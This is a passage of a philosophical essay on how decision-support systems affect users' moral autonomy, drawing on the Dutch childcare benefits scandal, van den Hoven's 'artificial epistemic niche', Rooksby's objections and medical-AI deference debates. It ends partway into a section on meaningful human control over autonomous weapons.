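# How decision-support systems preserve or erode the moral autonomy of the people who use them

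## What moral autonomy means when a computer advises the decision

A decision-support system is a computer system that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. Doctors consult such systems when choosing treatments, and benefits officials do so when selecting applications for closer review. The user has to answer for the decision afterwards. Moral autonomy here means that users decide what is right by their own judgement and can answer for it with their own reasons. Users can lose this autonomy while keeping the formal power to decide, and philosophers and designers of technology disagree about how to prevent that.

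### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Netherlands has a well-documented example. The state pays part of families' childcare costs, up to 96% for low-income households. It pays in advance, so parents may owe money back once the tax authorities, who run the scheme, calculate the final sum. In 2013 the tax authorities began to score applications with what they called a risk classification model. The fullest account in English is probably Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which relies heavily on a 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection authority.

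The tax authorities built the model by comparing past applications that had turned out correct with ones that had not. It contained several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. An application got one or more points for each factor whose criteria it met, depending on the factor's weight, and the points added up to a risk score. The model was self-learning, so it could change over time without a programmer rewriting it.

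Applications with low scores were approved automatically. Those with the highest scores went to an official, who reviewed them by hand and could label the applicant a fraudster. The official could read the application, ask the parents for more evidence and, at least formally, clear them. But nobody told the official why the score was high, so the official could not see that a lack of Dutch citizenship had raised a family's score, or judge whether the factors behind the score were relevant to that application.

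The tax authorities could reclaim everything a family had received, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a late contribution. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, and by June some 42,000 parents had come forward as victims.

Amnesty International itself calls the model a small part of the scandal. The rules were harsh, and managers had to show that fraud detection recovered enough money to pay for itself. One blanket rule treated anyone labelled a fraudster who owed more than €3,000 as having acted with intent or gross negligence, so they could not repay in instalments. Officials also acted badly when no risk score was involved. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. An official who had known how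 the model worked might well have gone along with it. Still, the tax authorities made officials responsible for judging whether a family had committed fraud, but withheld from them the grounds on which the system had selected that family.

The problem persists. Amnesty International (2026) lists risk profiling systems in Danish benefit fraud investigations and French residence permit applications alongside the Dutch one. In August 2025 the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) urged the tax office to draw up a plan for testing its automated selection tools against rules including Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing (*Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025). Whether an official's review amounts to a real decision is therefore both a legal and a philosophical question.

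### How much the computer does

Early builders of decision-support systems had the modest aim of assisting the person who decides. In *The Human in Command*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, Yildiz (2021) contrasts this with the aim of those who build expert systems, who try to replicate a human adviser. The two kinds of system have since merged. Some now run on rules written by experts, and others use machine learning to find patterns in data, which usually makes their advice harder to explain.

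Decision-support systems vary greatly in how much they take over. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003) defines automation as a device's independent accomplishment of a function that a human used to carry out. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) argue that automation does more than replace human activity, because it also changes what the human does. They set out a scale of ten levels of automation.

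| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses among them |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Chooses among the few |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Takes it or leaves it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the user approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Acts after a fixed time unless the user stops it | Can veto before the time runs out |
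| 7 | Acts, then informs the user | Finds out afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the user only on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the user only if its own rules call for it | May never find out |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the user | Nothing |

Decision support runs from level 2 to level 6. The term fits level 6 only loosely, because a user who is out of the room is treated as having decided by default.

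Parasuraman and colleagues apply the scale separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. This separation matters in the Dutch case, where the model did nearly all of the analysis. The model also decided applications with low scores, which puts it at level 7 or higher. It sent applications with high scores to an official to decide, without recommending a verdict. Anyone who looked only at the official's step would have found plenty of room for human judgement.

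So the scale shows how much power to act the user has kept, but very little about whether the user understands enough to exercise it. Yildiz similarly argues that the level of automation limits the room for moral autonomy without measuring how much of it the user has. His example is a system from Councyl, a Delft start-up. Experts choose between options in 20 to 40 invented cases, and a statistical model infers how much weight they gave to each criterion. For a new case, the system shows what percentage of those experts would approve. The system is at level 4 if it presents this percentage as advice, and at level 7 if the organisation connects the same model to a system that acts first and reports later.

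### What moral autonomy is

The idea of moral autonomy goes back to Immanuel Kant, who in 1785 described autonomy as the will's property of being a law to itself. For Kant, a person acts autonomously when they follow a principle that their own reason endorses, not merely an impulse or an order. Because reason binds everyone alike, the principle must also be one that the person could want everybody to follow.

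Read strictly, that seems hard to reconcile with taking advice from anyone, let alone a machine. Writing on freedom of expression in 1972, T. M. Scanlon gave a more workable standard, which Yildiz quotes at length. An autonomous person must see themselves as sovereign in deciding what to believe and in weighing reasons for action. They may rely on someone else's judgement only if they can offer "independent reasons for thinking their judgment likely to be correct", and they must weigh that judgement against contrary evidence.

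This standard is demanding, but it still allows a good deal of reliance. A doctor who knows that a scan-reading program has missed very few tumours in patients like hers has an independent reason to rely on it, even if she cannot follow its calculations. (Philosophers dispute whether a good track record is reason enough.) The Dutch official had the score but no explanation of how it was reached. Scanlon was also thinking of advice from people, whom one can ask what they mean, which is not possible with a bare score.

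Gerald Dworkin's account (1981) focuses on principles rather than beliefs. In one of the six characterisations he distinguishes, a person is morally autonomous if and only if they bear responsibility for their own moral theory and the principles they apply. They need not have invented the principles. The principles need not be good either, and on that point Dworkin requires less than Kant does. But users must take responsibility for the principles they act on, and a decision-support system can contain principles they have never seen. One bad moral principle of this kind is that a family without Dutch citizenship deserves more suspicion. To the extent that the score swayed officials, they applied this principle without knowing they were doing so, and it is hard to see how they could have taken responsibility for it in Dworkin's sense.

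Yildiz adds that the user must be in charge of both the situation and the system. Someone who takes the blame for decisions they have no power to change is a scapegoat, whatever their job title.

People often confuse moral autonomy with related ideas such as personal autonomy, which is control over one's own life. *Design for Human Autonomy*, a white paper from Delft (Van de Poel, Abou Eddahab-Burke and colleagues, 2025), reports a common definition of this kind, in which autonomy is the ability to decide, plan and act in pursuit of one's own goals. A doctor who chooses her own speciality and hours has plenty of personal autonomy, but if she prescribes whatever the system suggests, she has little moral autonomy at work.

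Moral autonomy does not require freedom from influence. A doctor who changes her diagnosis after a colleague points out a shadow on a scan has been influenced, but she is still judging for herself because she can see the shadow and say why it matters. Legal responsibility does not determine whether someone is morally autonomous either. An official who signs a decision may be legally liable for it without being able to give a reason for it, while a trainee doctor can reason her way to a treatment for which the hospital is liable.

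The people affected by a decision have autonomy too. The Dutch parents lost control over their own lives. Some lost their homes, and for years they had no way to contest what had happened to them. That harm is much graver than anything the officials suffered, but it is separate from the officials' loss of autonomy. An official who understood the model perfectly, agreed with it and applied it would have acted on their own principles, and the parents would have been no better off. The one connection between the two kinds of autonomy is explanation. Parents can contest a suspicion only if somebody can tell them what it rests on, and an official who does not know cannot tell them.

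### Why it matters apart from good outcomes

Suppose that a system gives the right answer more often than its users do. Why should anyone care whether the users judge for themselves?

The usual reason given for preserving moral autonomy is accountability. Yildiz collects several worries from research on automation. One is that a computer between people and the consequences of their actions creates psychological distance, which makes it easier to do harm. Another is that people start to treat a highly automated system as an agent with its own intentions. No one then ends up responsible, because the user feels that the system decided and it makes no sense to blame the system. When users have their own reasons for a decision, others can at least question those reasons and correct them if they are wrong.

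Another answer is that a person's own judgement is valuable in itself. Van de Poel and colleagues treat autonomy this way, and as part of human dignity. On this view, a professional who spends a career passing on verdicts she cannot explain has lost something, even if every verdict was right. Patients may reasonably object that they came for a correct diagnosis, not to preserve the doctor's dignity. The value of the doctor's judgement could perhaps justify a slower consultation, but hardly many missed tumours. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whom Yildiz cites, saw a trade-off between relying on an authority and keeping responsibility with the individual.

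The argument that users' moral autonomy protects against error is about outcomes when the system fails. Yildiz, following other Delft work, argues that present-day machines cannot make moral distinctions, so someone has to notice when a technically correct output would lead to a wrong act. A user who merely confirms the output adds no protection, but one who judges independently may add some if they catch more of the system's mistakes than they introduce. Whether users do so is an empirical question.

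### Building autonomy into a system

Sometimes a user's conscientiousness makes no difference because a design choice has already settled the matter. *ICT and Value Sensitive Design* (van den Hoven, 2007) gives the example of map software that planners use for cities, parks and forests. To work out which way water flows, an algorithm fills in hollows in the terrain. Many of those hollows are isolated wetlands that shelter species rare elsewhere, and filling them can remove them from the map. The programmers had not foreseen this, and the planners may not know about it. A planner who cares about wetlands still cannot consider one that her map doesn't show. Van den Hoven concludes that engineers must consider ethics from the start, when they write the specifications.

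Value-sensitive design is a method for doing that. Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, divide the work into three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat and combine as a project goes on:

- A conceptual investigation asks whom the system affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean. It covers indirect stakeholders, who feel the effects of a system without using it, as well as the direct stakeholders who do use it. In the Dutch case those would be the parents and the officials.
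- An empirical investigation studies the people, with interviews, surveys, experiments or observation. One thing to look for is a gap between what people say they do and what they actually do.
- A technical investigation studies the technology. Designers examine how its existing properties help or hinder a value, or they build new mechanisms to support it.

Their worked example is informed consent to cookies, the small files that websites store in a visitor's browser. The team broke consent down into disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement, then checked five years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer against these criteria. In 1999 both browsers still accepted all cookies by default, and neither told users about the possible harms. So the team redesigned an open-source browser to list cookies in a sidebar as websites set them, with more information a click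 away. After trials of the redesign, the team added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, because people who face too many requests for consent begin to agree or refuse by rote. An "Are you sure?" pop-up meant to protect a user's autonomy could fail for the same reason.

Designers must take two more steps to turn a value into something a programmer can build. They translate the value into norms for a particular context, and then the norms into design requirements, a process Van de Poel and colleagues call specification. Suppose a team had done this for the Dutch risk model. The value is the official's moral autonomy, which the team takes to mean that officials can give their own reasons for a decision. The norm for this office might then be that an official may label an applicant a fraudster only on grounds that the official has checked in the file and can state.

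Under this norm, the screen must list the factors that raised the score and the points each one added. The software must refuse a fraud label until the official has entered a reason and linked it to a document. Clearing an applicant must take no more effort than flagging one. The team would then have officials try a prototype on invented files, some with misleading scores, and read what they wrote. If the officials typed the same sentence every time, the design would have failed, even though the software met every requirement.

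The tax authorities would also have wanted speed. Van de Poel and colleagues list several ways to handle such a conflict. Designers can weigh the values on a common scale, set a minimum for each, look for a new design that avoids the conflict, or specify a value differently. Here the team might demand a full written justification for an accusation of fraud and accept less for correcting a small sum.

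A different team could have chosen a different norm, such as requiring officials to read the file and form a view before they see any score, and would have produced a different system. The method does not determine which norm is right, which some critics attribute to its lack of an ethical theory.

Designers have come to understand autonomy in more than one way. The Delft white paper distinguishes autonomy as agency (a person can make intentional decisions), as freedom (nobody interferes with their choices) and as responsibility (they can give reasons for what they chose). How much of each is enough depends on the setting, so designers have to ask the people involved which decisions they expect to control. The paper proposes seven principles for AI systems. Three concern the design process, including giving stakeholders room to negotiate those expectations. The other four concern the system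 itself: a way for humans to override it, information about how it works, an interface that does not manipulate, and support for collective as well as individual autonomy.

The paper also distinguishes securing autonomy from facilitating it. Securing autonomy means keeping a system from damaging people's ability to decide, while facilitating it means helping people make choices they could not otherwise make. Securing autonomy may even leave people with fewer options, provided they still have good reasons for accepting the system.

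Van de Poel and colleagues concede that their contributors paid most attention to agency and left freedom and responsibility largely implicit. This gap matters for users of decision-support systems because responsibility is the conception closest to moral autonomy. An override button gives users agency. The Dutch officials had something like one, because they could clear a family, but they lacked the information they needed to judge when to do so.

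There are four views about what users need beyond the power to overrule the system. The first, which van den Hoven has developed into a set of conditions, is that users must be able to check the system's claims before they have to act on them. The second is that the system's behaviour must respond to human moral reasons, and at least one person who understands the system must take responsibility for the outcome. The third is that users must keep their expertise, since even a fully transparent system doesn't help someone who has lost the skill to judge its advice. The fourth is that the system must leave room for users' own values, because two competent people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about what to do.

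## The view that users must be able to check the system

Jeroen van den Hoven worked out this view in a 1998 handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility, Public Office and Information Technology*. It concerns disasters that happen when somebody acts on wrong information from a computer. That person helped cause the disaster but may not be morally responsible for it, because they had no way of finding out the information was wrong.

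Organisations adopt such systems for good reasons. In *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, van den Hoven calls their attraction "epistemic empowerment", meaning that a computer helps people reason and decide in ways they otherwise could not. He worries that users may come to rely so heavily on the computer that they stop thinking for themselves about what is right and can no longer account to others for what they did. *How to be a responsible slave* (Rooksby, 2009) reconstructs van den Hoven's 1998 argument in detail before criticising it.

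### Depending on an expert

The argument starts from the fact that everyone relies on experts for some of their beliefs. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists beliefs for which he has no evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He relies on people who know about such things. A person is epistemically dependent when they have good reason to believe what an expert says but cannot assess for themselves whether it is true.

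This good reason is unusual because it is evidence about the expert. A patient who learns that her cardiologist trained for years and has examined her heart carefully gains no new evidence about her heart, so the case for the diagnosis is exactly as strong as it was before. If the cardiologist showed her his evidence, she might not understand it.

Hardwig concludes that laypeople cannot rationally refuse to defer to those they acknowledge as experts. Laypeople can raise an objection, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is any good. He does allow them to ask other experts about a particular expert, and to refuse to defer if they find that the expert is lying, has a stake in the matter or is covering for colleagues. When experts disagree, laypeople can suspend belief if the situation allows it.

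Hardwig accepts that relying on claims one has not checked undermines intellectual autonomy, but he thinks people who insisted on checking everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, which is worse. Experts also rely on claims they have not checked. He describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data alone. Many of the 99 would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper.

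Depending on a decision-support system differs a little from depending on a human expert. A scoring program has not conducted an inquiry in the way a cardiologist has, so the user's good reason for relying on it has to be that it is usually right. The user is also often an expert. A radiologist who could read a scan herself depends on a program because she has no time to do so or cannot see how the program reached its result, and better design could change both.

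### The artificial epistemic niche

Van den Hoven adds an account of the workplace to Hardwig's work. He uses the term "artificial epistemic niche" for a computerised workplace in which users cannot check the system's claims before they must act. He gives four conditions that, as Rooksby reads him, are together sufficient for a niche. Each describes something that goes wrong, so its opposite is a requirement for the people who design the system or run the workplace.

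| Condition | What makes it hold | Requirement that follows from its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| No scrutiny | Nobody can get at what all the computers are doing (inaccessibility), or nobody can keep track of it all (intractability) | Users can see the grounds for a piece of advice and follow how it came about |
| Pressure | There is very little time, somebody has to decide, and no expertise is available from outside | Users have time to weigh the advice, or may postpone the decision, or can reach an outside expert |
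| Error | The system may have a flawed specification or model of the world, brittleness, bugs, faults that testing and proof cannot rule out, or behaviour that emerges when people connect several systems | Designers find and remove what errors they can, disclose the known limits, and give users a way to notice and report the rest |
| Closure to questioning | Given the other conditions, users cannot question the system as people question experts to find out whether they are reliable | Users can learn how reliable the system is on cases like theirs, and can question it or someone who answers for it |

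Access is not enough for scrutiny. A hospital could publish every line of a program's code and its doctors might still have no idea why the program flagged one patient. They would have access without tractability, which is the user's ability to follow how a piece of advice came about. (Whether explanations actually help users reject wrong advice is a matter for experiments.)

Users are more likely to notice some errors than others. A planner who has walked through a wetland may notice a flaw in the map software's model of the world, such as showing the wetland as dry land. She is unlikely to anticipate brittleness, where a program that works well on familiar cases fails badly just outside them. Emergent behaviour can surprise even the designers. The literal opposite of the error condition is freedom from error, which no team can guarantee because it can test only some of the inputs a program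 will receive. The requirement in the table is therefore weaker.

The condition about questioning concerns how people normally decide whom to trust. They ask the expert why, try out a counterexample or speak to a colleague. Hardwig's layperson can do most of this, but a user in a niche gets a score they cannot question and has no time to find a colleague. Rooksby says this condition is not really separate from the other three, and logically she seems to be right, since van den Hoven derives it from them. It is still useful to designers because it explains that users need access and time to find out whether they should trust the advice.

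Meeting one of the requirements may not be enough. The Dutch benefits officials could ask parents for more documents before deciding, so they were probably not under the kind of time pressure that van den Hoven describes. They may not have worked in a niche as he defines it. But they did not know why a family's score was high. Epistemic dependence requires a good reason to believe the score, and it isn't clear that they had one. Designers who want to let users judge should treat the four requirements as a set. A later survey of users starts from the same four requirements.

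### From dependence to lost responsibility

Van den Hoven's argument, as Rooksby reconstructs it, runs as follows:

1. The user is epistemically dependent on the system. She has good reason to believe its claims but cannot assess their truth.
2. She works in an artificial epistemic niche that includes the system.
3. A user who is epistemically dependent on a system and works in such a niche is "epistemically enslaved" to it.
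4. An epistemically enslaved user does not know the grounds on which the claims she accepts are true. She therefore lacks intellectual autonomy.
5. Without intellectual autonomy she cannot decide for herself what to do or fully justify her actions to others. Both abilities are part of moral autonomy, so she lacks that too.
6. Someone without moral autonomy is not morally responsible for a disaster that results from using the system.

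Step 3 is a definition, and the word "enslaved" is stronger than the definition justifies. Most of the controversial claims are in steps 4 to 6. Van den Hoven supports step 4 by arguing that people cannot simply choose what to believe, and that an organisation trains its staff to take the system's model of the world as accurate. He concludes that a user in a niche has no choice but to believe what the screen shows.

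The argument also sets a higher standard than Scanlon does. On his account, a system's good record can give the user an independent reason to rely on it, so step 1 alone does not threaten her autonomy. The threat comes from step 2, because the niche gives her no chance to weigh contrary evidence.

### The French police case

In one of van den Hoven's cases, incorrect information from a computer led French police officers to believe that a car was stolen, and they shot and killed the driver. Rooksby uses the same case to argue against van den Hoven.

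The officers seem to satisfy steps 1 and 2. They had good reason to believe the police computer, since such records are presumably right most of the time. They could not check how the record had come about, and they could hardly stop to investigate it with the car in front of them. So they can fairly be called epistemically enslaved with respect to one claim, that this car was stolen.

However, the computer gave the officers an apparent fact without recommending what to do about it. In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, it gathered information and left the selection of a decision entirely to the officers. Rooksby assumes that they could have done something less deadly, such as following the car or blocking the road.

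She then applies a test for excuses from the philosopher Ronald Milo. Ignorance excuses people only if they could not reasonably have avoided it and, given that ignorance, could not have avoided the act. The officers may meet the first condition, but they fail the second because someone who wrongly believes that a car is stolen can still refrain from shooting its driver.

Even if the record had been correct, shooting someone merely for driving a stolen car would have been wrong, so the error in the record cannot excuse the officers. They might have had some other justification, for instance if the driver had tried to run them over, but that would have nothing to do with the computer. The false record explains why they were interested in the car, but it does not take away their responsibility for the shooting. The case is therefore a poor illustration of step 6.

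### Rooksby's objections

Rooksby thinks that epistemic enslavement is far too common to have the consequences van den Hoven claims. She says his definition might make her enslaved to her mechanic, the makers of her power tools and even her own glasses. She cannot cross-examine the people who made these things, and they may have made mistakes. Only the pressure condition goes beyond ordinary dependence, but people often have to act quickly on someone else's word. If step 6 were true, people would be responsible for much less than anyone supposes.

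This objection draws an absurd conclusion from the argument without showing which step is false. Her examples are also weaker than they look. Someone who doubts a mechanic can usually leave the car and ask another one, so the pressure condition fails. A better example might be an anaesthetist watching a monitor of the patient's blood oxygen. She has seconds to react and cannot open the device, yet nobody thinks she has stopped being a responsible doctor. This suggests that step 5 is the weak point, because she doesn't know the grounds for the reading but does know what a low reading means and why she acts on it. The objection refutes the claim that every case of enslavement destroys moral autonomy, but some cases may still do so.

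Van den Hoven supports step 4 by claiming that users in a niche must believe what the system shows. Rooksby denies this too. People cannot believe at will, but it does not follow that they have to believe every instrument. She borrows L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between believing something, which is feeling that it is true, and accepting it, which is deciding to use it as a premise in one's reasoning. Suppose an air traffic controller sees a plane heading for a runway that her system shows as clear. She may go on believing her eyes and yet accept that the runway is clear, because the system is generally far more reliable than she is. If there is a crash, she can say that it was rational to defer to the system, but not that she was compelled to.

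The distinction refutes the claim about compulsion. It weakens step 4 less, which is only the claim that users do not know the grounds for the claims they accept. That remains true of a user who accepts a claim without believing it. A controller who acts against what she can see is also an odd model of intellectual autonomy. Rooksby concedes that users may have "no reasonable alternative" to accepting the system's information, and she leaves aside the question of when they should trust their own judgement instead. The controller in her example has grounds for doubt only because she can see the runway, so she would lose those grounds if the airport moved her to a room without windows.

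Her most effective objection is that even if a user has no choice about what to accept as true, she may have a choice about what to do, and she is then responsible for that choice. She draws this from the police case. The objection refutes, as general claims, both the step from intellectual to moral autonomy (step 5) and the conclusion about responsibility (step 6).

Rooksby's objection works best for systems that only inform. Rooksby accepts that users have no real choice when a system gives them orders and there is no reasonable alternative to obeying. Many decision-support systems fall between these extremes. A program that proposes one treatment leaves the doctor formally free to choose another, but the value of that freedom depends on whether she has any basis for using it. The objection shows that discretion can preserve responsibility, but not that users with formal discretion can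 always exercise it well.

### Responsibility before the decision

Van den Hoven still holds users partly responsible. Building on work by the political theorist Robert Goodin, he argues that a person with a task has a responsibility to see that it gets done and another to see that no harm comes of doing it. He adds a further duty, which he calls meta-task responsibility, to make sure in advance that conditions will allow the person to fulfil both.

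This shifts the moral question to an earlier time. A driver who has fallen asleep cannot steer, but she could have decided not to set out exhausted. Similarly, a user who has seconds to respond to an alarm may have had months to ask how it works. Epistemic enslavement is then a partial excuse at best, since she is still answerable for having worked under those conditions. Van den Hoven assigns this duty to IT professionals as well as users.

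Rooksby replies that he asks too much of individual users. She starts with a man who has to feed his dog and plans to take the bus to the butcher's every Saturday. He has to keep his Saturdays free and find out which bus to catch. Rooksby calls these duties internal because they concern his own capacities and plans. He may also have external duties, such as making sure the shop will have the meat. She thinks that even for a man acting alone, external duties make sense only if they require no more than reasonable steps.

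Most users work in organisations, where the external duties multiply. Each employee would have to make sure that the equipment works, that colleagues do their part, and that everyone those colleagues rely on does theirs. Rooksby argues that the duty to make the whole arrangement safe belongs to the group. When people commit to a joint task and one of them can't do their part, the others must make up for it together. No particular member has to do so until the group has decided who will.

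She adds that users can rarely find bugs or predict emergent behaviour, and that if they hire an expert to look, they cannot assess the expert's report. She also points out that users may be unable to tell what an information system has computed from what people have entered. A false stolen-car report, for example, could come from a software fault or from a clerk. If junior employees had to guarantee the accuracy of everything on their screens, they would also have to catch their superiors' mistakes and lies.

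These objections are convincing against a duty to guarantee that the system works, but much less so against a duty to notice that one has no means of checking it. The Dutch officials couldn't have audited the risk model, but they would have needed no technical skill to see that the files came without reasons and to ask why. Rooksby's concern about hierarchy still seems right, since a junior official might not have been able to ask safely.

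Rooksby's alternative keeps meta-task responsibilities but assigns them first to the organisation, which should then distribute them according to what produces good outcomes and what is fair. Anyone who receives such a duty should get working time to fulfil it, and staff should get better training in the system so that they can use whatever discretion they have. Since hardly anyone spends all day in a niche, employees can also use calmer hours to think about how the system behaves and whether the time pressure is necessary. They need somewhere to report what they find, and Rooksby suggests internal ombudsmen and anonymous complaints centres, which she takes from Mark Bovens. She also mentions a proposal by Bovens and Stavros Zouridis to review the computer systems involved whenever a public body introduces new executive rules.

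This division of labour is fairer than van den Hoven's, but Rooksby admits that it may leave nobody obvious to answer for a disaster. She treats that as a different sort of problem, though for the people harmed it is a large part of the same one. She also says that her account of group duties fits best where equals decide together how to divide the work, which does not describe a hospital or a tax office. An organisation that adopts her proposal would at least have to name the person who receives complaints and has the power to suspend the system.

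### Harmful epistemic dependence

Van den Hoven and his Delft colleagues have since restated the view for medicine. In the newer version, the user can still think perfectly well, but morality seems to require her to do what the system recommends.

Pozzi and van den Hoven (2023), in *Physicians' Professional Role in Clinical Care*, discuss an intensive care system, developed by Hyland and colleagues (2020), that predicts whether a patient's circulation is about to fail. They argue that doctors have a prima facie moral reason to follow such a system, one that holds unless something outweighs it, because the system is arguably the most advanced technical support available. Only solid grounds from outside the system could outweigh that reason. Doctors often cannot obtain such grounds, because they cannot see how the system reached its output and do not have time to investigate. A doctor who departs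 from the output anyway takes a moral risk that she cannot justify "then and there".

In *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*, Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025) describe epistemic dependence as harmful when a clinician's inability to assess a system's output on the spot implies a moral obligation to comply with it.

A doctor may get an alarm about a patient who looks stable to her. If she treats the patient and the alarm was false, she can say that she followed the best tool available. If she ignores the alarm and the patient dies, she has to explain why she thought she knew better, and she may only be able to say that the patient looked fine. The two mistakes might be equally likely and equally bad for the patient, but the first is much easier to defend, and a conscientious doctor will feel that difference at least as strongly as a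 careless one.

Rooksby's objection about belief does not apply to this version, because Pozzi and colleagues do not need to claim that doctors must believe the output. A doctor can be convinced that the alarm is false and still be obliged to act on it, just as Rooksby's air traffic controller could accept that the runway was clear without believing it. Her counterexample to the 1998 argument is now a fairly typical case of what worries Pozzi and colleagues.

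The objection that dependence is ordinary is also weaker now, because only harmful dependence matters. Yet people often have to follow an instrument they cannot check. A pilot flying through cloud, for example, ought to trust her instruments over her sense of balance. So an obligation to comply is not harmful in itself. Gaultier (2021) remarks in *When is epistemic dependence disvaluable?* that philosophers have found it surprisingly difficult to say what is wrong with the problematic forms of dependence.

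Being able to check a system plausibly matters because it lets a doctor give reasons specific to her patient. If she follows a reliable system without checking it, she still has a reason, which is that the system is usually right, and Kant would hardly say that people lose their autonomy by doing what they judge to be their duty. But she would give the same reason for every patient. When a family asks why she treated their father as she did, she can tell them about the system's record but nothing about him. She also can't recognise the patients for whom the system is wrong.

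Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether users can check the system. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that doctors can be justified in believing an opaque algorithm's output, though they do not claim that this justification alone makes it right to act on the output. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that relying on opaque systems undermines doctors' knowledge when the stakes are high. A doctor could accept both claims, since a belief can be justified without amounting to knowledge.

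Rooksby's point about discretion is a stronger objection to the newer version of the argument. She had already conceded part of it, because a doctor who is morally obliged to comply has no reasonable alternative, even if the software lets her choose one. But the intensive-care system predicts circulatory failure. Pozzi and van den Hoven say it allows doctors to intervene promptly, and a prediction leaves open what they should do. The doctor may be obliged to take the alarm seriously and go to the bedside, but it doesn't follow that she must give a particular drug. As in the police case, accepting the information does not settle what to do, although it comes closer to doing so here. The argument fits systems that recommend a specific treatment better than it fits this example.

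A doctor who cannot assess a system's recommendation is obliged to follow it only if she has reason to think the system is more likely than she is to be right about patients like this one. Following an unchecked recommendation is a moral risk too, since the treatment may do harm. The most advanced system available can still do worse than an experienced doctor, so calling a system the "most advanced technological support" does not establish that she should defer to it.

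### When a doctor may disagree

Pozzi has since argued, with Sand and Jongsma, against a general rule of deference in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (2026). The paper discusses a 75-year-old patient with sudden shortness of breath, whose scan shows a small blood clot in the lung. Blood thinners are the standard treatment, but the patient has kidney disease and has bled from the gut before, so the drugs could cause serious bleeding. Some studies suggest that such small clots do not always need treatment, and the clinical guidelines leave room for judgement.

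An invented system called PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners for a patient. The hospital has used it for more than five years, and its recommendations are about as good as those of human clinicians. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would rather give no drugs and monitor the patient closely. PE-TER has compared the patient with similar patients who did best on the full dose. Dr Parker has seen that the patient is stable and has heard that earlier bad experiences make the patient afraid of bleeding. PE-TER may be unable to take into account what the patient says about living with the illness.

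Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma argue that Dr Parker should not simply defer, even to a system with a strong record, because she is answerable to the patient and must be able to reconstruct the reasons for the treatment. But they don't conclude that doctors should always overrule the system. They think the kind of disagreement and the evidence on each side matter, and that both the doctor and the system may be partly right.

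Dr Parker is not in a niche, because she has evidence that does not come from PE-TER and time to talk to the patient. Her case therefore doesn't refute the idea of harmful epistemic dependence, but it does show how much the obligation to comply depends on the absence of such evidence. If she had only a minute to decide, the patient were unconscious and the system were known to outperform her, she would probably have to follow its recommendation. The argument applies only when all three conditions hold, and in much of medicine at least one does not.

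### Designing the niche

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that designing the niche suitably can address harmful dependence. Telling doctors to be more critical is poor advice if they have no means of evaluating the system. Pozzi and van den Hoven describe a second-order responsibility of designers to build a working environment that protects doctors' autonomy and responsibility. Doctors share this duty, individually and collectively. They must make sure that the environment allows them to do what they ought to do, and keep monitoring whether it still does. Designers and the profession therefore carry part of the meta-task responsibility, which partly answers Rooksby's complaint about the burden on individual users.

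Pozzi and van den Hoven also mention automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system without due scrutiny, and report the suggestion that doctors be trained in what AI systems can and cannot do. They are concerned, too, that doctors discount patients' testimony. Some systems predict whether a patient is likely to misuse opioid painkillers, and doctors often find the score more credible than what the patient tells them. A doctor who does this discards one of the few sources of evidence that do not depend on the system.

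The four requirements are responsibilities more than specifications, but they would suggest concrete measures for the intensive-care alarm. The screen could show which measurements had changed and set off the alarm, so that the doctor could repeat one of them at the bedside. Designers could issue the warning earlier to give her time to examine the patient, though this would produce more false alarms. The hospital could tell her how often the alarm had been wrong for similar patients and keep a senior colleague available. After each alarm she could record whether it had been right, and someone would have to read those records.

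Some decisions must still be made too quickly for users to check the system's advice. A doctor with ten seconds and no independent evidence cannot judge the advice, even with a better screen. The hospital can decide in advance, with its doctors, when staff should follow the alarm without question, and take responsibility for that rule. The doctors would be exercising their moral autonomy when they agreed to the rule, and the hospital should not pretend afterwards that the doctor on duty made a free decision at the bedside.

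## The view that the system must answer to human reasons

If a hospital requires staff to follow an alarm without question, the people who wrote that rule weeks earlier control the outcome, rather than the staff at the bedside. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that people can control a system from a distance, without checking each of its decisions, as long as its behaviour responds to human moral reasons and somebody who understands it answers for what it does.

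### From autonomous weapons to guidance control

The theory grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention after launch. Critics say these weapons cannot make the distinctions that the laws of war require, such as between civilians and combatants. Some also hold that no machine should control whether a person lives or dies, however well it works. If such a weapon kills unlawfully, there may be nobody whom a court or anyone else can fairly blame, a problem philosophers call a responsibility gap.

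The campaign group Article 36 turned these worries into a principle that humans must keep meaningful control over the use of lethal force. Many scholars and policymakers accepted it, but nobody had worked out in detail what made control meaningful, so engineers did not know what to build.

A weapon can have a person in the loop and still not be under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an operator who pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on. She can affect the attack but has no information to base a decision on. Another operator might have the information but be unable to react properly, or might misjudge what the weapon can do. A law that held either of them responsible could be unfair and hard to enforce.

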